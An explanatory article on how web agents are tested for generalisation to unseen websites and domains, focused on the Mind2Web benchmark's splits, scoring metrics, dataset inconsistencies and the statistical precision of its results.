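# How well multimodal web agents generalise to unseen websites and domains

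## What does it mean for a web agent to generalise?

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in a web browser for a user. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a flight, and the agent works towards it as a person would, by clicking buttons, typing into fields and picking options from menus. Most web agents are built on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text. A multimodal agent takes in images as well as text, so it can work from a picture of the page. An agent generalises when it succeeds in situations that its training did not cover, which for a web agent chiefly means websites absent from its training data. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of over 2,000 tasks on real websites that researchers still use to measure this ability.

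### One step of one task

One task in Mind2Web is to compare the fare types for one adult flying from Springfield, Illinois, to Austin, Texas, on April 29, 2023. Suppose the agent has already typed "Springfield" into the departure field of an airline's site and clicked the button for Springfield's airport. It now receives the goal, the current page and a list of those two actions. It returns the next action, which specifies an element on the page (the destination field) and an operation on it (typing "Austin"). The browser executes the action, the page changes, and the agent receives the new page. Mind2Web allows three operations (clicking, typing and selecting an option), and its tasks take about seven actions on average.

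Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, write the same loop as a formula:

*a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ, *T*, {*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁})

Here π is the agent, *T* is the task, *s*ₜ is what the agent observes at step *t*, and the braces contain all its earlier actions. The observation consists of the page's HTML and a screenshot. The action *a*ₜ is a triple (*e*, *o*, *v*) of element, operation and value, where the value is empty for a click.

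The HTML code and the screenshot give the agent different information. The browser turns the code into the DOM, a tree of all the elements on the page, which lets a program refer to any element exactly. But the code is long and cluttered, and it omits information inside images. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a page with 423 elements whose code came to 186,490 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text, while the screenshot took up only 1,445. The screenshot shows what a person would see but does not identify elements, so an agent that has decided to click "Find Your Truck" on a car rental site must still match those words to one element in the tree, a step researchers call grounding. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, often described the right action but then failed to find the right element for it.

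### Why no training set is enough

Netcraft's *July 2026 Web Server Survey* (2026) received responses from about 1.49 billion websites, of which some 217 million were active, judging by its market-share figures. Mind2Web covers 137 websites, and a collection a thousand times larger would still include less than 0.1% of the active ones. These counts overstate the problem somewhat, since people spend much of their time on a small number of popular sites, and Deng and colleagues chose Mind2Web's sites by popularity in the United States. Still, they concluded that nobody could collect enough data to cover every website, and that a general agent would have to work on sites, and even in whole subject areas, that were absent from its training data.

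Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *AdaptAgent*, argue that proprietary workflows and enterprise websites will stay unseen however large the training data grows. According to Mo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *EntWorld*, the data is hard to collect because privacy rules protect recordings of real work in these systems, and annotation is expensive because only people who know the job can do it. The software also comes in many versions. Its screens are denser than those of the shopping and travel sites on which most agents practise, and it enforces strict rules about order. An accountant, for example, cannot post an invoice until someone has approved the purchase order and checked the stock. Mo and colleagues did without private recordings by generating tasks from the databases of open-source business applications. Researchers can test agents on these applications instead, though they still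 lack access to any one company's own system.

### Three things that can be new

A task can be unfamiliar to an agent because the goal, the website or the domain is new. Here, a domain is a subject area such as travel or shopping, not an internet address. Verma and colleagues ask whether an agent that has watched someone book a flight on delta.com could then check visa requirements on united.com, another travel site, or book a driving test on dol.wa.gov, a government site in a different domain.

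Suppose a web agent's training data includes flight bookings on Delta's site, and a user asks it for a Delta flight on another route, for two people, with a refundable fare. Only the goal is new, so almost everything the agent learned still applies, including where the search form is, how the calendar opens, and which page follows which. It can do much of the task by repeating what worked before, but it still has to work out details, such as how to find a filter for refundable fares that no training task used.

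Now the user wants the same flight from United, and the training data contains nothing from United's site. The agent's knowledge of Delta's layout is useless or even harmful, because the button it expects may be somewhere else or do something else. The agent can still use what it learned about the order of steps, since airlines generally ask for the route and dates, then show flights, then fares, then ask for passenger details. It can also use airline terms such as "one-way" and "layover", and interface conventions that most sites share, such as a calendar icon that opens a date picker or a magnifying glass that starts a search.

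When the task is booking a driving test, the agent also can't rely on a familiar order of steps. A licensing office might require a permit number first, then a location, then a time slot. The agent can still use what it knows of interface conventions, because government forms have fields, menus and submit buttons like any others. It can also use whatever its language model learned about driving tests from ordinary text, which may be a lot.

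Deng and colleagues' first results only partly support the idea that each of these cases is harder than the one before. Their models did clearly worse on websites they had not been trained on, but about equally well on new sites in familiar domains and on sites in new domains. The researchers suggest that language models can already use common sense to break a task into sensible steps, whatever the subject, and that the difficulty lies in turning those steps into the right clicks on a site with its own design and logic.

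Later work gives more direct evidence that interface conventions carry over. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label the interactions in 15,700 tasks from four existing datasets, including Mind2Web. They merged duplicates, added interactions missing from the datasets and dropped rare ones. This left 37 interactions that are not specific to any site, such as filtering a list with a slider or editing a spreadsheet cell. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on about 3,100 short recordings made on websites they had built, most showing a single interaction. On 13 of their sites that were held out from training, the model's success rate on single interactions rose by 24.9 percentage points.

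The same team built the training sites and the test sites, which probably makes the transfer look easier than it would be between sites built by different teams. Perhaps more tellingly, practice on single interactions did not directly make the model better at whole tasks. For that, Pham-Dinh and colleagues had to add a planner, the same Qwen model without the extra training, which splits the task into steps and hands them over one at a time. The combined system improved on unseen sites, including those in three outside test collections. So an agent can know how to use a slider on a new site without knowing when to use it.

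Conventions that an agent has rarely practised may not carry over at all. Dragging made up 0.3% of the labels in the four source datasets. The ten agents that Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested passed an average of 12.4% of the steps that required dragging or similar gestures, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest group of skills.

### Training data, test data and held-out data

A model learns from a training set. For a web agent, this usually consists of trajectories, which are recordings of the pages someone visited and the actions they took to complete a task. Training adjusts the model until its choices resemble the recorded ones. Researchers then score the model on a test set. Their score can indicate how well the model generalises only if the test set is held-out data, meaning data that the developers kept out of training.

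What a web agent's test score measures depends on which tasks were held back from training. If the tasks were chosen at random, the agent has probably trained on others from the same websites, so the test measures how it handles new goals. Testing it on new websites requires holding back every task from certain sites, and testing it on new domains requires holding back every site in a subject area. Mind2Web has a test set of each kind, called cross-task, cross-website and cross-domain.

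Many researchers test only whether an agent can handle new goals. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Weasel*, observe that recent studies mostly train on some of the tasks in one environment and test on the rest. Such a test can miss poor transfer to other sites. In their own experiments, Qwen3-8B, which was already fairly capable, improved little or not at all on other collections after training on 52,000 recorded steps from a dataset called AgentTrek. Without further training, its success rate rose from 16.4% to 17.7% on WebArena-Lite, whose tasks run on locally hosted copies of realistic websites, and fell from 35.2% to 33.3% on the simpler tasks of WorkArena, which uses business software. Qwen2.5-7B, an older and weaker model, gained more from the same data, rising from 5.5% to 10.9% on WebArena-Lite.

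Researchers' labels for their tests are not a reliable guide to what they held out of training. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) trains agents on copies of sites from Mind2Web's list and excludes every site that overlaps with the test data, so the test sites are properly held out. The paper calls the result "cross-domain generalization", but its condition concerns websites and tasks and does not require a new subject area. In Mind2Web's terms, this is closer to a cross-website test.

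The meaning of generalisation also depends on who must find the situation new. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a general work on assessing AI, distinguishes situations new to the system from those new to both the system and its developer. Suppose an agent's training data contains nothing from United's site, but an engineer studies the site and adds a tip about its date picker to the agent's instructions. The agent is generalising by the looser standard but not by the stricter one, because part of the solution came from someone who had seen the site.

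### Generalisation and adaptation

Everything so far assumes that the agent gets no help on a new website. Verma and colleagues propose giving it one or two human demonstrations, either in the model's prompt or as data for a short round of further training. They call this adaptation and distinguish it from the generalisation that comes from large-scale training alone. Adaptation may be the more practical goal for a company with an internal system, since recording two demonstrations is far easier than recording thousands.

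A score after adaptation measures something different from a score without it. When Verma and colleagues test a prompted agent on new websites, they use one task from each site as the demonstration and score the agent on that site's remaining tasks, so the site is no longer wholly unfamiliar. The agent is more like the Delta customer with a new route, except that it has one example, while a trained agent might have a dozen.

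However, including examples in a prompt does not always amount to adaptation. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three worked steps, from a restaurant-booking site, an airline and a car rental firm, before asking it about other websites. Those examples show the model what form its answer should take but contain no information about the layout of the site being tested, so this still tests generalisation.

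### An earlier version of the three levels

Testing at three levels is older than Mind2Web. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020) applied it in *Beyond I.I.D* to question answering over knowledge bases, which are large stores of facts that link entities through named relations. Yu Gu and Yu Su, who both worked on that paper, later worked on Mind2Web, where the discussion of results is headed "Three Levels of Generalization".

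Their complaint was much the same as the later one about websites. Users can ask so many different questions that no training set will cover them, yet most studies drew test questions from the same pool as the training questions. Gu and colleagues defined their levels by the parts of which a question consists, meaning its relations, its classes of thing and functions such as counting:

- **I.i.d.** (short for "independent and identically distributed"): every part of the question occurs in the training data, and the question comes from the same distribution as the training questions.
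- **Compositional:** every part occurs in training, but the particular combination does not. A model might have met theatres, seating capacity and producers separately, and now has to find theatres with at least 10,000 seats that staged a given producer's work.
- **Zero-shot:** at least one part never occurs in training, and perhaps the whole domain is missing.

They built a dataset of 64,331 questions on this plan and drew half of the test questions from held-out domains. One of their comparisons shows a large difference between models that the usual i.i.d. test would have mostly missed. They tested two versions of the same question-answering model, one using BERT, a language model with broad prior training on text, and the other using an older, simpler way of representing words. On i.i.d. questions, the BERT version scored 53.9 and the other 51.6 on F1, a measure of answer accuracy that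 runs to 100. On zero-shot questions, the BERT version scored 29.3 and the other 3.1.

The levels only partly fit websites. A cross-task test resembles the i.i.d. level and a cross-domain test resembles the zero-shot level, but an unknown airline site is more than a new combination of known parts, because its buttons and menus are new objects, even if they are of familiar kinds. A knowledge base comes with a complete list of its relations and classes, so Gu and colleagues could check for every question whether training had covered each part. The web has no such list, so Mind2Web holds out whole websites and whole domains instead, and a held-out site may still have a great deal in common with a training site.

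## How does Mind2Web separate seen websites, unseen websites and unseen domains?

Deng and colleagues collected all of Mind2Web's tasks in one effort, with one recording tool and one set of rules for the workers, and then divided them into a training set and three test sets. If a model scores worse on one test set than another, the recording method is therefore unlikely to be the reason, though the websites may still differ in difficulty.

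### Collecting the tasks

Deng and colleagues began with five subject areas, which they call top-level domains: Travel, Shopping, Service, Entertainment and Information. They divided these into 31 secondary domains, such as airlines, and hand-picked three to five representative websites for each, guided by similarweb.com's US popularity ranking. This gave them 137 websites.

Mind2Web's tasks came from workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker chose a website and saw ten sample tasks, drawn at random from 50 that ChatGPT had written for that site. One sample for American Airlines was to book a round trip from New York to London for under $800. The worker then proposed up to five new tasks, which had to take several interactions and state a goal rather than a list of steps. The researchers rejected proposals too similar to the samples or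 to tasks they had already accepted. They stopped offering a site once it had about 20 tasks, which kept the number of tasks per site roughly equal.

Workers then demonstrated the accepted tasks. They first practised without recording and closed any pop-up windows, then went back to the home page and performed the task. At each step, the worker clicked an element. The tool highlighted it without passing the click to the website, and the worker then chose an operation for the tool to carry out. For actions that would have affected other people, such as posting a comment or scheduling an appointment, the worker could choose a fake click, which the tool recorded but never executed. The tool also saved every page, including its code, layout and network traffic, so researchers can test an agent on these pages without visiting the site.

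Deng and colleagues checked all 2,411 demonstrations. They discarded 61, changed the task description in 390 of the others and cut unnecessary steps from 187. The 2,350 remaining tasks take 7.3 actions on average.

Even the unseen websites in Mind2Web are popular in the United States and mostly in English, and the researchers kept only those that their tool could access without problems. The recordings also leave out pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to try to block bots. A good score on the unseen sites is therefore weak evidence that an agent could handle a small German shop's website with a cookie banner. Real users often ask for things a site can't do, but Mind2Web's tasks fit its websites unusually well, because each worker practised on the site before confirming the task description and the researchers then edited descriptions to match the recorded actions.

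### Dividing them into four sets

Deng and colleagues made the division in this order:

1. They held out every website in two top-level domains, Information and Service. Their 912 tasks form the cross-domain set.
2. From the other three domains (Travel, Shopping and Entertainment), they held out 10 websites. Their 177 tasks form the cross-website set.
3. From the 1,261 tasks that remained, they drew 20% at random. These 252 tasks, from 69 websites, form the cross-task set.
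4. The other 1,009 tasks, from 73 websites, became the training set.

Mind2Web drew the cross-task test tasks at random after removing the held-out websites, so all the cross-task websites also appear in training. The draw did not account for which site a task came from, and four of the 73 training sites ended up with no test tasks. It also did not prevent a test task from nearly repeating a training task on the same site.

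| Set | Tasks | Websites | Familiar from training | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,009 | 73 | – | – |
| Cross-task | 252 | 69 | The website and its domain | The task |
| Cross-website | 177 | 10 | The domain | The website and the task |
| Cross-domain | 912 | 54 | Only what websites in general share | The domain, the website and the task |

The training and test sets use all 2,350 tasks, so there is no separate validation set for comparing versions of a model before the final test. Developers have to set aside some training tasks for this or risk tuning the model to the test tasks.

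The cross-website set tests agents on new websites, but only of kinds that also appear in training. According to Zheng and colleagues, its 10 websites belong to nine secondary domains, so at most two can come from the same one. Each secondary domain has at least three sites, which leaves at least one for training. An agent tested on an unseen airline site, for example, has been trained on another airline's site. Mind2Web has no test between this and the cross-domain set, such as one that removes every hotel site from training but keeps the airline sites.

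Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Synapse*, measured how far the test tasks are from the training tasks. They combined each task's description with the names of its website and domain, and converted the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each test task, they retrieved the most similar training examples. The average distance was 17.0 for the cross-task set, 24.3 for the cross-website set and 32.9 for the cross-domain set. This order is expected from the design, but the measure partly guarantees it, since a task on an unseen website can never match the website name of a training task.

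Mind2Web also uses only one split. Deng and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with other domains held out, such as Travel and Shopping, so any cross-domain result applies to Information and Service in particular. The cross-website result depends even more on chance because it comes from only 10 sites.

### How many websites are in each set?

The published website counts are inconsistent. Deng and colleagues report 73 websites in the training set and 73 in the cross-domain set. Adding the 10 cross-website sites gives 156, but the whole dataset has only 137. They also describe the cross-website set as "10 websites from each remaining top-level domain", which would mean 30 sites, not 10.

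Verma and colleagues count 10 sites in the cross-website set, as do Zheng and colleagues in their table of the multimodal version. If that count is right and the training set has 73 sites, the cross-domain set has the remaining 54 of Mind2Web's 137 sites.

The number of tasks per website supports both corrections. Mind2Web aimed for about 20 task proposals per site, so each site should have a similar number of tasks. The average across the whole dataset is 17.2. The cross-website set has 17.7 tasks per site if it has 10 sites, but 5.9 if it has 30. The cross-domain set has 16.9 per site with 54 sites and 12.5 with 73. The 73 was probably copied by mistake from the description of the training set, and later papers have repeated it.

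Zheng and colleagues list 53 cross-domain websites, one fewer than the subtraction gives. Their version of the dataset has fewer test tasks, so one website most likely lost all of its tasks. The cross-task set also shrank, from 69 websites to 64.

The task counts are better supported. The dataset card from the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that published Mind2Web, has the same four numbers as the paper, and they add up to 2,350.

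Deng and colleagues group the 31 secondary domains into five domains, which the split uses. Zheng and colleagues write that there are 12 "high-level domains".

### Adding screenshots

The original Mind2Web recordings contain everything needed to show a page as a user would see it, but Deng and colleagues' agent used only the text. The images were also inconvenient to obtain because they were part of a raw download of about 300 gigabytes. Zheng and colleagues matched each page's HTML with its screenshot and released the result as Multimodal-Mind2Web. Each row of this dataset represents one action and contains the screenshot, the HTML, the task, the correct operation, the elements that count as correct, and other elements from the page as wrong answers.

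According to the dataset card for *Multimodal-Mind2Web*, people checked the three test sets to confirm that pages had rendered properly and elements were visible. The training set was not checked and may contain broken screenshots. Only the test sets shrank, presumably because Zheng and colleagues removed tasks that failed the check. The table below compares the two versions, with action counts for the original taken from *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation* (2024).

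| Set | Tasks, original | Tasks, multimodal | Actions, original | Actions, multimodal | Actions per task, original | Actions per task, multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,009 | 1,009 | 7,775 | 7,775 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Cross-task | 252 | 177 | 2,094 | 1,339 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Cross-website | 177 | 142 | 1,373 | 1,019 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Cross-domain | 912 | 694 | 5,911 | 4,060 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

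The original cross-website set and the multimodal cross-task set both happen to contain 177 tasks, so a reader can't tell them apart by size alone. Verma and colleagues count 174 tasks in the multimodal cross-task set, three fewer than the dataset card, but their counts for the other two multimodal sets match the card's.

The check removed 30% of the tasks in the cross-task set, 24% in the cross-domain set and 20% in the cross-website set. The average task also became shorter in all three. If the check removed only whole tasks, those it removed from the cross-task and cross-website sets averaged about 10 actions. This would make sense because a task with more pages is more likely to include a broken one. The check may also have removed single steps from tasks it kept. Either way, the multimodal test sets contain fewer long tasks, which give agents the most trouble.

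The dataset version seems to have little effect on scores for single steps. Deng and colleagues' fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a text-only model, got 52.0% of steps right on the original cross-task set, 38.9% on the cross-website set and 39.6% on the cross-domain set. Zheng and colleagues report 53.5%, 41.1% and 38.9% for a fine-tuned model of the same type. Retraining alone might produce differences this large, but they are enough that a gain of a point or two between papers means little if the papers used different versions.

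Broken screenshots in the training set could matter more for multimodal agents. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model that took in images and found no clear gain over the text-only model. They mention faulty training images and an image encoder that was poor at fine detail as possible reasons.

In both versions, cross-domain tasks are also shorter than the others. In the multimodal version their pages are simpler too, averaging 494 elements compared with 607 in the cross-task set and 612 in the cross-website set, so an agent has fewer wrong elements to choose from. An unfamiliar domain might therefore make a task harder while the simpler page makes it easier, and the score would show only the net effect. This weakens the inference Deng and colleagues drew from similar cross-website and cross-domain scores, that new domains add no difficulty beyond that of new websites.

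The multimodal version is now a common way to run Mind2Web. Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests hosted by the UK government, includes an implementation that downloads the multimodal data and offers all three test sets. Its documentation, last updated in December 2025, lists the default as the training set in one place and the cross-domain set in another, so a score from this tool is hard to interpret unless the person who ran it names the set.

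### Other ways to hold data out

Mind2Web varies the task, the website and the domain, but agents can meet other unfamiliar conditions too. McGill NLP's *WebLINX* (2024) introduced a dataset of web browsing by dialogue, in which one person gives instructions in a chat and another carries them out in the browser. The dataset has four test sets for conditions outside the training data. One covers unseen websites, much like Mind2Web's cross-website set. The others cover unseen subcategories of website, users from a new geographic region, and users who can't see the screen.

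*WebLINX* includes a subcategory test that partly fills the gap between Mind2Web's cross-website and cross-domain sets. It sorts its websites into eight categories and 50 subcategories, and holds out some subcategories rather than whole categories. This makes a failure easier to attribute to an unfamiliar kind of site within a broader category. But the researchers automatically held out the subcategories with the fewest demonstrations, to keep the test set to a reasonable size, and rare kinds of website may be unusual in other ways. Some subcategories are also almost identical, such as "Recipe" and "Cooking" or "Stay" and "Stays", so one can be missing from training while the other is present.

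The test with users who can't see the screen changes the instructions rather than the website. Someone looking at the page can tell the agent to click the second result, while someone who can't see it has to describe what they want. If an agent does worse with users who can't see the screen, it may have relied on other users to do some of the navigation. Mind2Web can't test for this, because each task has one fixed description from a worker who knew the site. The regional test is harder to interpret, because people in another region may both use different websites and phrase their requests differently.

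AndroidControl, a 2024 dataset of recorded tasks in Android apps, has test sets for unseen apps, unseen categories of app and unseen tasks. The first two correspond roughly to Mind2Web's cross-website and cross-domain sets. AndroidControl also has an ordinary test set that resembles the training data, so it measures performance on unseen tasks separately from performance on familiar ones. Mind2Web's cross-task set mixes new kinds of task with tasks that change little more than a date or a city, and the overall score doesn't separate them.

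More recent projects also test on unseen websites but enforce the separation differently. *WebGym* (2026) removed every training task on a website that appears in its test set. This left 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites, although the 20 most common sites account for about half of the tasks. The rule guarantees unseen websites but doesn't hold out any subject area. With so many training sites, most test sites probably closely resemble at least one of them, so this is an easier test of generalisation than Mind2Web's, where training covers only 73 sites.

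Separating websites is also harder when one task uses several of them. Every Mind2Web task stays on a single website, so each task clearly belongs to one side of the split. The 65 websites that Pham-Dinh and colleagues built share a fictional city, and a booking on one site can appear in the calendar on another. They held out 13 sites and tested on 62 tasks that start on one of them, but three of these tasks also use a training site. Another three tasks start on a training site and later move to a held-out one, and the researchers left those out of both training and testing.

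## How are the three test sets scored, and how precise are the scores?

A Mind2Web score compares an agent's choices with one recorded demonstration, step by step, on saved copies of the pages. The agent never actually carries out the task. Deng and colleagues report four measures for each test set:

- Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable page element.
- Operation F1 is a measure of how closely the agent's operation, including any text it types or option it selects, matches the recorded one.
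- Step success rate is the share of steps at which both the element and the operation are right.
- Task success rate is the share of tasks in which every step is right.

F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of the agent's words that also occur in the recorded operation, and recall (*R*) is the share of the recorded words that the agent produced.

Take an invented task: find a train from Boston to New York for two adults.

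| Step | Recorded action | Agent's action | Element | Operation F1 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type "Boston" in the From field | The same | Right | 1 | Right |
| 2 | Type "New York" in the To field | Type "New York City" in the To field | Right | 0.86 | Wrong |
| 3 | Select "2" in the Adults menu | Select "2" in the Children menu | Wrong | 1 | Wrong |
| 4 | Click Search | The same | Right | 1 | Right |

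At step 2, the agent's operation has four words (type, New, York, City), and three of them are in the recorded operation. Precision is therefore 3/4, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.86. Over the whole task, the agent has an element accuracy of 75%, an operation F1 of 96%, a step success rate of 50% and a task success rate of zero.

Operation F1 is the weakest measure of whether an agent can use a website, because an agent that clicks the wrong button still gets a full score if the demonstrator also clicked something. On the cross-task set, GPT-3.5 had an operation F1 of 56.6 but picked the right element in only 20.3% of steps.

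For every metric except task success, Deng and colleagues average within each task before they average across tasks. Suppose an agent gets all 3 steps of one task right and 6 of the 12 steps of another. It has completed 9 of 15 steps correctly, or 60%, but its reported score would be 75%, the mean of 100% and 50%. If agents do worse on long tasks, this method gives them a higher score than a plain count of steps would.

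### The agent always gets the correct history

Deng and colleagues score each step as if the agent had completed all the earlier steps correctly, so its mistakes don't carry over. At step 3 of the train example, the page and the list of past actions both show the correct entry, "New York", instead of the agent's own answer, "New York City". On a real site, the agent's answer might have brought up the wrong station, causing the rest of the task to fail.

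The same rule prevents agents from showing that they can recover from errors. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4V noticed that a phone number was in an invalid format and worked out how to correct it. Mind2Web's demonstrations contain few chances to do this because its researchers cut unnecessary steps from them.

The correct history can also reveal part of the answer. When a site offers several routes to the same product, the past actions show which route the demonstrator took.

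### From steps to whole tasks

A task counts as a success only if every step is right, so even a moderate error rate per step leaves few successful tasks. Flan-T5-XL's step success rate on the cross-task set is 52.0%. If steps were independent and every task took that set's average of 8.3 actions, the model would complete 0.52^8.3 of its tasks, or about 0.4%. The paper reports 5.2%, or 13 tasks out of 252.

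Part of the difference comes from variation in task length. Zheng and colleagues sampled 90 tasks from the three test sets: 37 take up to four actions, 35 take five to nine, and 18 take ten or more. If tasks in these groups took exactly 3, 7 and 13 actions, an agent with a step rate of 52% would complete 14% of the short tasks, 1% of the middle group and almost none of the long ones, or 6.2% overall. If all 90 tasks had the same average length, it would complete only 1.4%. Cross-task tasks are longer than those in this sample, so variation in length probably explains less of the 5.2% cross-task score.

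Errors also cluster in particular tasks, because an agent may understand one site well and another poorly. If every task takes seven steps and an agent gets 80% of steps right on half of the tasks and 24% on the rest, it averages 52% but completes about 10% of the tasks. With a 52% chance of getting each step right on every task, it would complete about 1%.

Offline task success therefore mostly measures performance on short tasks on sites that are easy for the agent, and each score depends on very few completed tasks. On the cross-website set, Flan-T5-XL completed 9 of 177 tasks and the smaller Flan-T5-L completed 2, although their step success rates were only 3.6 points apart. On the cross-task set, the smaller model completed 18 tasks and the larger one 13. GPT-4 scored 2.0% on all three sets, completing one of the 50 tasks that Deng and colleagues could afford to run on each. Zheng and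 colleagues consider task success too strict for offline testing and concentrate on the other three measures.

### The candidate filter

The pages in Mind2Web have 1,135 elements on average, too many for the language models of 2023 to handle easily. Deng and colleagues reduced them in stages:

1. Simple rules removed elements that were invisible or carried little meaning. This left an average of 580 and kept the correct element in 94.7% of cases in the training data.
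2. A small language model, DeBERTa, scored each remaining element against the task and the previous actions. The 50 highest-scoring elements went through.
3. The main model received these candidates as multiple-choice questions, each with up to five elements and a "none" option. When it picked elements from more than one group, they went into a new round, until one was left or the model had rejected them all.

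DeBERTa's 50 top-ranked elements included the correct one for 88.9% of steps on the cross-task set, 85.3% on the cross-website set and 85.7% on the cross-domain set. When the correct element was missing, the main model could not get the step right, so it was certain to fail roughly 11% of cross-task steps and 15% of cross-website steps.

Deng and colleagues trained the filter on Mind2Web's training set, so it also does worse on unfamiliar websites, which adds to any gap between the test sets. This effect seems small. Flan-T5-XL's element accuracy was 55.1% on the cross-task set and 42.0% on the cross-website set. Dividing each figure by the filter's recall gives an accuracy of about 62% and 49% on steps where the right element was available. If the filter had worked as well on the new websites as on the familiar ones, the cross-website score would have been about 43.8%. By this rough estimate,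 the filter accounts for about 2 points of the 13-point gap.

The filter also makes it harder to say that a model has had no training on Mind2Web, because a prompted model that may never have trained on the dataset still relies on a filter that has. Zheng and colleagues used this filter to prepare the choices for GPT-4V, and Inspect Evals downloads the filter's stored rankings instead of running its own.

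Details of this set-up can change a score a lot. To save money, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the top 10 candidates, which must have lowered the highest score it could reach. It picked the right element at 41.6% of cross-task steps, while Inspect Evals reports 56.7% for GPT-4 on the same set. The two runs covered different numbers of tasks and may have used different versions of GPT-4, so the number of candidates is only one possible reason for the difference. The Inspect Evals documentation also suggests that the unusual multiple-choice format favours models fine-tuned on it. Deng and colleagues found a related problem with GPT-3.5, which chose "none" too often, apparently because no single page was enough to finish the task.

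### Right actions that count as wrong

Most web tasks have more than one solution, but Mind2Web records only one for each task. An agent that sets the departure date before the destination is marked wrong on both steps if the demonstrator did them in the opposite order. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such cases produce false failures. The dataset contains only the pages the demonstrator visited, so nobody can follow the agent's alternative to see whether it would have worked.

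The scoring code handles one version of the problem. A button often contains a separate text element, and clicking either has the same effect. The code finds the nearest clickable element that contains the labelled one, or uses the labelled element itself if it is clickable, and accepts that element and everything visible inside it. The researchers checked 100 cases by hand and found that the rule worked. But it can't help when two separate elements do the same job, such as a "next page" arrow and a link to page 2.

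Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, classified by hand the errors that Gemini 1.5 Pro made in a run of 168 samples from the cross-website set:

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Reasonable action that differs from the recording | 39.2% |
| Filters used differently or in another order | 11.4% |
| Faulty reasoning | 21.5% |
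| Confusion between similar elements | 20.3% |
| Suspected fault in the dataset | 7.6% |

For example, when the task was to buy Nike shoes, opening the Nike brand page counted as "reasonable" even though the demonstrator had gone to the "Shoes" category. By this count, about half of the errors may not have been errors. This is probably an overestimate, because the agent might still have failed the task after a reasonable first click. Röder and colleagues also rescored their results, accepting an action if it appeared elsewhere in the same demonstration and the order didn't matter. This raised scores by up to 8.3%, but it only corrects cases like filters applied in a different order, not the larger group of reasonable actions.

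Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024) make a bigger change in *ScribeAgent*. They trained open models on recordings of people using business and consumer websites, then tested them on Mind2Web without its training data. Their agents often clicked a text field before typing in it, whereas the expected action in Mind2Web is to type straight away. The agents also chose elements nested inside the labelled one. Shen and colleagues write that the official scoring rejects these, which is hard to reconcile with Deng and colleagues' account of their own rule.

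Shen and colleagues relaxed the scoring to accept nested elements. When the agent worked from the whole page without the candidate filter, they also accepted any element with the same tag and text as the correct one. They also describe an adjustment that turns clicks on text fields into typing. The table has the results for their larger model.

| Set-up and measure | Cross-task, strict → relaxed | Cross-website, strict → relaxed | Cross-domain, strict → relaxed |
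|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter: element accuracy | 38.0 → 58.0 | 34.1 → 67.3 | 39.4 → 62.0 |
| Without filter: step success | 35.6 → 52.0 | 32.5 → 59.8 | 37.3 → 52.9 |
| Without filter: task success | 0 → 5.7 | 0 → 11.8 | 0 → 10.8 |
| With filter: step success | 51.2 → 51.3 | 51.3 → 51.9 | 51.2 → 51.4 |

With the filter, relaxing the labels made almost no difference. Shen and colleagues already replaced the agent's choice with the highest-ranked candidate that contained it, which solved most of the problem with nested elements. The large gains without the filter can't all be corrections of unfair failures, because some pages have several identical buttons, such as a "Schedule" button beside each of several appointments, and matching by tag and text would accept any of them. Rewriting clicks as typing is even more lenient, since it changes the agent's answer.

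The relaxed rules raised scores more on some test sets than on others. Without the filter, the cross-website set had the lowest step success rate under strict scoring and the highest under relaxed scoring. Differences in score between the test sets may therefore partly reflect how many duplicate buttons and alternative routes the websites have, and not only how well agents generalise.

False failures may also affect some models more than others. Zheng and colleagues ran the same 90 tasks offline and on live sites, where a person judged the outcome. Their GPT-4V agent completed 3.3% of tasks offline and 37.8% live, while the fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL rose only from 4.4% to 8.9%, probably because fine-tuning teaches a model the demonstrators' habits, so it takes the recorded route more often. When Zheng and colleagues allowed one wrong step per task offline, Flan-T5-XL's score rose to 24.4%, far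 above its live result. On a live site, one wrong step can ruin the steps after it, but offline scoring misses this effect because it restores the correct history.

Tests that check only the outcome of a task don't penalise an agent for taking a different route, but they still mark some successes as failures. *WebArena-Lite* uses automatic checks of outcomes such as the final answer or the state of the page. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) compares these checks with human review of all 165 tasks and counts GPT-5.5's successes that the checks missed.

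### How precise are the scores?

Even with perfect labels, a score from 177 tasks would be uncertain, because another 177 tasks would have given a different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

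SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Flan-T5-XL's score of 5.1% on the cross-website set has a standard error of √(0.051 × 0.949 / 177), or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 1.8% to 8.3%.

This interval is unreliable for small test sets and for scores near zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that a model with no successes gets a standard error of zero, as if its failure were certain. They simulated thousands of small tests and found that such intervals missed the true value too often, while the alternative Wilson interval did well. For 9 successes in 177 tasks, the Wilson interval runs from 2.7% to 9.4%, and for no successes it runs from 0% to 2.1%.

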